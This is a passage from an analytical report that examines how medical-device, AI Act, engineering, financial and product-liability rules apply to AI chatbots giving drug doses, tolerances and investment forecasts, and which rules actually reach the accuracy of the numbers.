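However, a tool that meets all four conditions is exempt from the FDA's device rules, so the agency doesn't check how often the tool's doses are wrong and relies on doctors to catch the errors.

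Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers doesn't qualify for the exemption. One of the FDA's examples of a device is an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals, blood sugar and planned exercise.

### Why a general chatbot can fall outside

A chatbot that tells a parent how much ibuprofen to give seems to do much the same thing as the insulin app, but its legal status depends on what its maker intends. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) notes that OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It argues that this disclaimer isn't enough, because the FDA can also consider a product's design and how the company knows people use it.

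The article's argument from known use is fairly strong, since OpenAI itself publishes figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about health. Its argument that missing safeguards are evidence of intent is less convincing, because a search engine will also answer dose questions from anyone, and few people would call it a medical device.

The FDA has not taken the article's view. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA*, its then commissioner, Marty Makary, said in January 2026 that software "simply providing information" could operate without FDA regulation, as long as the company doesn't market it as medical-grade. In Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, Makary gave ChatGPT as an example of something that provides information, and argued that doctors should choose among competing products for their patients. That argument doesn't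 apply to patients who ask a chatbot because they have no doctor to consult.

The FDA does review narrower products. In December 2025 it cleared an app from UpDoc that talks patients through insulin adjustments under a plan their doctor has set. UpDoc calls it the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. A general chatbot can generate an insulin dose itself without the clearance that UpDoc needed.

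### Accuracy tests that the FDA is considering

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should assess devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, lists ten areas for testing, including doses that depend on weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values, and whether answers change when someone repeats or rewords the question. Another area is calibration, where false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. Assistants made most of these errors in the dosing tests, so these areas are worth testing.

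Under the proposal, information alone can also be risky. Advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose ranks as high risk even if the software only displays it, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rank.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, supports this because pre-release tests cover only one version and can bankrupt small firms. Monitoring would also catch rarer errors. If one dose in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of missing the error, while a million real answers would contain about 100 such doses. But patients would receive those doses before anyone found the pattern.

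The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, so none of this is policy yet. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices and that formal guidance could take months or years. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI companies, supports a risk-based framework in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that a badly designed one could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

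### Medical software in Britain and the European Union

The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, also starts with the developer's intended purpose. In its 2023 post *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*, it wrote that general language models whose developers make no medical claims "are unlikely to qualify as medical devices". Models that a company develops, adapts or directs towards medical purposes probably do qualify.

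The MHRA's later *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a programme that tries out medical AI products under supervision, shows a weakness in this test. It notes that the manufacturer's intent doesn't always determine what a language model produces. A company can sincerely intend its chatbot for general use, and the chatbot can still recommend thousands of doses a day.

OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that whether software is a medical device in the EU depends almost entirely on what its maker claims it does. That explanation is based on the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), which is not legally binding, though the device regulation it interprets is. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs approval from an outside assessment body.

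That approval also brings the software into the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must ensure an "appropriate" level of accuracy, declare that level and allow for effective human oversight. The Act doesn't set a number for "appropriate", so the acceptable error rate for a dosing tool would depend on technical standards and the assessor's judgement.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and until December 2, 2027 for separate high-risk uses such as credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also change how the AI Act lists the device rules, which could alter the duties again.

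Under the EU AI Act, general chatbots have the much lighter duty of making clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system. The Act's transparency rules have generally applied since August 2, 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. This duty does not cover accuracy, so a chatbot that gives ten times the right dose could still comply with it.

### The engineer who signs

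In the United States, state laws require a licensed engineer to sign and seal the plans for most large buildings and public works. The engineer is then responsible for the numbers in those plans, whatever their source. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids members to sign plans that are outside their competence or were not prepared under their direction and control.

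The society's ethics board has applied this rule to AI. It considered an engineer who had used AI software to draft design documents and reviewed them only briefly. The documents contained misaligned dimensions and omitted safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep proper control of the work, but it didn't object to the software.

This duty works best for permitted ranges, such as the limits for a 25 mm fit, which an engineer can check in a table within a minute. Checking a fatigue life of 3,000,000 cycles may require laboratory tests, and the rule on signatures doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

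Many machined parts are never reviewed by a licensed engineer, because most American states exempt employees who design a manufacturer's products from licensing. Britain doesn't require a licence for most engineering work either, although chartered engineers must follow their institution's code of conduct. For these parts, the main legal constraints are contracts and the manufacturer's liability for defective products.

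A technical standard usually becomes binding only when a law, contract or drawing refers to it. If a customer's drawing specifies an H7/g6 fit, the supplier has to meet those limits. A supplier who makes the shaft to limits that a chatbot gave from the wrong row of a tolerance table breaches the order, even if the shaft turns smoothly. A building code becomes law when a state or city adopts it, and the adopted edition applies even after a newer one comes out.

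Courts have made some of these texts easier to check. In 2023, an American appeals court ruled that a nonprofit could post standards online for free once laws had incorporated them, and in 2024 the EU's highest court ordered access to several toy safety standards. An assistant could quote such standards directly instead of relying on a supplier's copy, but a standard that no law refers to can still cost money.

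European law puts the main duty on the company that makes the machine. The July amendments moved the EU's machinery regulation to a part of the AI Act under which fewer of the Act's duties apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a shift to sector-specific rules. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, which excludes systems that only assist users. Orrick points out that AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety still counts as a safety component. A chatbot that helps a designer choose a tolerance, even for a brake, probably falls outside the definition because it isn't part of the machine.

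### Financial advice and forecasts

American law requires most people who give investment advice for pay to register and to act in their clients' interests. It exempts publishers of general advice, and in 1985 the Supreme Court applied that exemption to an investment newsletter because the newsletter didn't tailor its advice to individual readers. A chatbot fits neither category well. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as an investment adviser, but ChatGPT, unlike a newsletter, can take a user's age, debts and savings into account.

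The rules are clearer for firms that are already regulated. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to text from AI as they do to text from employees. Brokers' communications must be fair and balanced, and FINRA has long restricted forecasts of investment performance. A broker could therefore break the rules by forecasting a return of "6% to 8% next year", even though a general chatbot gives such forecasts freely.

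EU rules for investment firms come closer to regulating what a range contains. A firm that gives clients a forecast must base it on reasonable assumptions and objective data, cover both good and bad market conditions, and warn that forecasts are not a reliable guide to future performance. For a volatile stock, a forecast of "6% to 8%" would probably fail because it leaves out bad markets. But a firm can meet these requirements without checking how often returns fell inside its past ranges.

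ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, told firms in 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions that involve AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority likewise relies mainly on its existing rules, including a requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Neither approach makes the developer of a general chatbot an investment firm.

Under the international Basel standards, a bank that uses its own model to set capital against trading losses must count how many times in about 250 trading days its losses exceed the model's 99% limit for one-day losses. An accurate model should have two or three such misses. Up to four bring no penalty, five or more raise the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more suggest that the model is faulty. A model whose 99% limits held only 65% of the time, the average for AI assistants on the Science Olympiad questions,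 would have about 88 misses.

This is the closest thing to a legal test of coverage in any of the three sectors. It allows for bad luck, since an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more misses in a year. It also makes an overconfident model expensive to use.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator issued guidance on model risk that described comparing outcomes with the ranges around a model's forecasts and investigating any that fell outside them. It also called for reviewers with enough independence and expertise to challenge the model. British banks with approval to use their own models to calculate capital requirements have had to follow similar principles since 2024. A bank could test a chatbot's forecasts in this way, but an individual investor would have to record the forecasts and outcomes in a spreadsheet, which would take a long time.

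### The providers' own policies

OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, bar people from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The policy restricts what users may do with ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed, after some news reports took the policy to mean that it would stop answering medical questions.

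Anthropic's 2025 policy sets extra requirements for businesses that use Claude to give consumers medical or financial advice. A qualified professional must review the advice before the consumer gets it, and the business must disclose that it used AI. The review could catch a wrong dose in a clinic's app, but the policy doesn't require one when someone asks Claude directly.

AI providers' usage policies are contracts, so a company can change them at any time. A provider can use them to argue that a user ignored the terms, but that argument is weaker when the product readily gives the advice its terms discourage.

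### Product liability

The people suing OpenAI over medical advice argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. In its statement on the Nelson case, Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safeguards or robust testing, knowing that people used it to decide whether they needed care. To win on this theory, the plaintiffs must persuade a court that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

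In 2025, a Florida federal court gave some support to the first step when it ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. It allowed product claims about defects in a chatbot app, but not about the ideas or expressions within it. A dose range could count as either, because the numbers are text but a company's decision to let a model give doses from memory is part of the app's design. The ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind the California courts hearing the Nelson suit.

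Older cases differ on whether printed information counts as a product. Several American courts have treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots rely on their exact values. But in 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court compared charts to a compass and the book to a guide on using one. A dose range from an AI assistant resembles a chart because people act directly on the figures, but the conversation around it is more like the book.

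If courts treat chatbots as products, a plaintiff could argue that a safer design was available, because purpose-built calculators prevented most wrong answers in the clinical calculation trials. OpenAI could reply that no calculator covers every question people ask. That reply is weaker when the safe answer was to give no dose and tell the person to go to hospital.

A product liability claim is harder to win over a financial forecast with too narrow a range than over a wrong drug dose. An investor's single loss doesn't show that the product was defective, since even good ranges sometimes miss the actual result. The investor would need data on how often the product's ranges contained the actual result across many similar questions, and would also have to overcome the usual American rule against recovering purely financial losses through product liability.

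The EU's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 and expressly includes software. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries and damaged property without proof of negligence, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses. Its preamble excludes information as such. The EU's highest court drew a similar distinction in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for "two to five hours" instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the error didn't make the newspaper a defective product. European courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that makes the same mistake is faulty software or only a source of wrong information.

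### Licences and the doctor in between

The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. This claim doesn't depend on accuracy, because an unlicensed person breaks the law by treating patients even if every dose is right. A ban on these grounds would remove correct answers along with wrong ones. California's AB 489 is narrower. It prohibits AI systems from implying that they hold a medical licence, so a chatbot can comply without giving more accurate doses.

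Drug companies have a defence that chatbot companies mostly lack. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug's manufacturer has to warn doctors but not patients directly. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* explains that the doctrine assumes doctors understand the risks, know the patient and can pass on the right warnings. No doctor fills that role when someone asks ChatGPT for a dose at home. New Jersey's highest court has refused to apply the doctrine where a drug company advertised directly to consumers. The maker of a tool for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, has a better argument for using the defence, though the doctor would still need enough information to notice a wrong number.

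### The comparison with pharmacists

One proposal is to hold chatbots to duties that American courts have developed for pharmacists. The pharmacist cases concern errors much like those in the dosing tests.

In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (Pennsylvania, 1986), a woman had a prescription to use a headache medicine every four hours, with no stated maximum. She took far too much, and the jury put 65% of the blame on the pharmacy. Chatbots made a similar mistake when they approved a painkiller dose without applying every limit on the label. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (Illinois, 2002), the court held that a pharmacy had to warn a customer, or call her doctor, when its records showed an allergy that made the drug dangerous. By this reasoning, a chatbot should use what the user has already told it about other drugs or kidney disease.

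In 1994, an Indiana court recognised a pharmacist's duty to stop refilling a dangerous drug when a customer was using it up unreasonably fast. That duty could apply to a chatbot's long conversations about drug use. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), Massachusetts' highest court upheld a $357,000 verdict against a pharmacy that had given a customer a list of side effects that left out a serious one. A chatbot that warns about a drug combination and then suggests a dose may similarly leave the user thinking that the danger has been dealt with.

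The comparison with pharmacists is useful because it concerns the number and the patient's details and doesn't require a refusal. But a pharmacist has a licence, a doctor's prescription and a record of the customer's medicines, while a chatbot may have only two lines from a stranger. A duty based on what the company already knows could also encourage it to keep less information about its users, and a broad duty to warn could produce the kind of alerts that hospital doctors mostly override.

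The Petrie-Flom Center notes that no court has yet set a standard of reasonable care for AI systems that give advice on drugs. It proposes one based on the rule for doctors, who may advise patients about the risks of illegal drugs but may not supply them.

### The case for allowing the advice

OpenAI's strongest legal defence is probably that its chatbot's answer did not cause the harm. People who take a wrong dose may also have drunk alcohol, ignored a warning or seen a doctor who missed the problem. The company can also argue that its answers are speech, or that it never offered medical care. Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts, fits poorly because a chatbot writes the answer itself.

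*Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, published by the pro-deregulation group Free the People, argues that the FDA's approach would force companies to remove medical functions from consumer chatbots, and that the present rules discourage companies from improving those functions. The second objection holds for any test based on intent. A company that adds a verified dose table and advertises it may turn its chatbot into a medical device, while one that leaves the model to answer from memory can keep calling its chatbot a general assistant.

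The group proposes letting companies compete to make the safest product. Competition improves what customers can see, such as speed and clear writing, but they can't easily tell a wrong dose range from a right one. Competition would work better if companies had to publish comparable error rates. An exemption for tools that show the current label would address the problem more directly, by rewarding a safer design instead of penalising it.

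### Which rules reach the number

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for clinical software | Makers who want to avoid device regulation | A basis that the professional can review | Disclosure and the professional |
| EU AI Act, high-risk medical software (from August 2028) | Mainly the maker | Appropriate accuracy, declared metrics and human oversight | Accuracy |
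| EU AI Act, general chatbots | The provider | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Disclosure |
| Engineer's signature | The licensed engineer | Competence and control over the work | The professional |
| Tolerance on a drawing | The supplier | A part within the limits | Accuracy, once someone measures the part |
| EU rules on forecasts | Investment firms | Reasonable assumptions, good and bad markets, and a warning | Disclosure and, in part, accuracy |
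| Basel tests of trading models | Banks that use their own models | A count of losses beyond the 99% limit | Coverage |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies | Users and business customers | A professional's involvement in certain uses | The professional |

Finance has the strictest test for numeric ranges, but that test protects banks and the financial system more than savers. Engineering rules cover the finished part more reliably than the advice used to make it. Medicine will have the broadest accuracy rules once the EU's duties for high-risk AI apply, but only for software that its makers intend for a medical purpose.

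Consumer protection law can fill part of the gap for general chatbots when a company advertises their accuracy. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patients' records to hospitals and had advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. The settlement required the company to explain how it calculated any such figures, but a similar requirement would not affect a chatbot company that publishes no error rate for its doses or forecasts.
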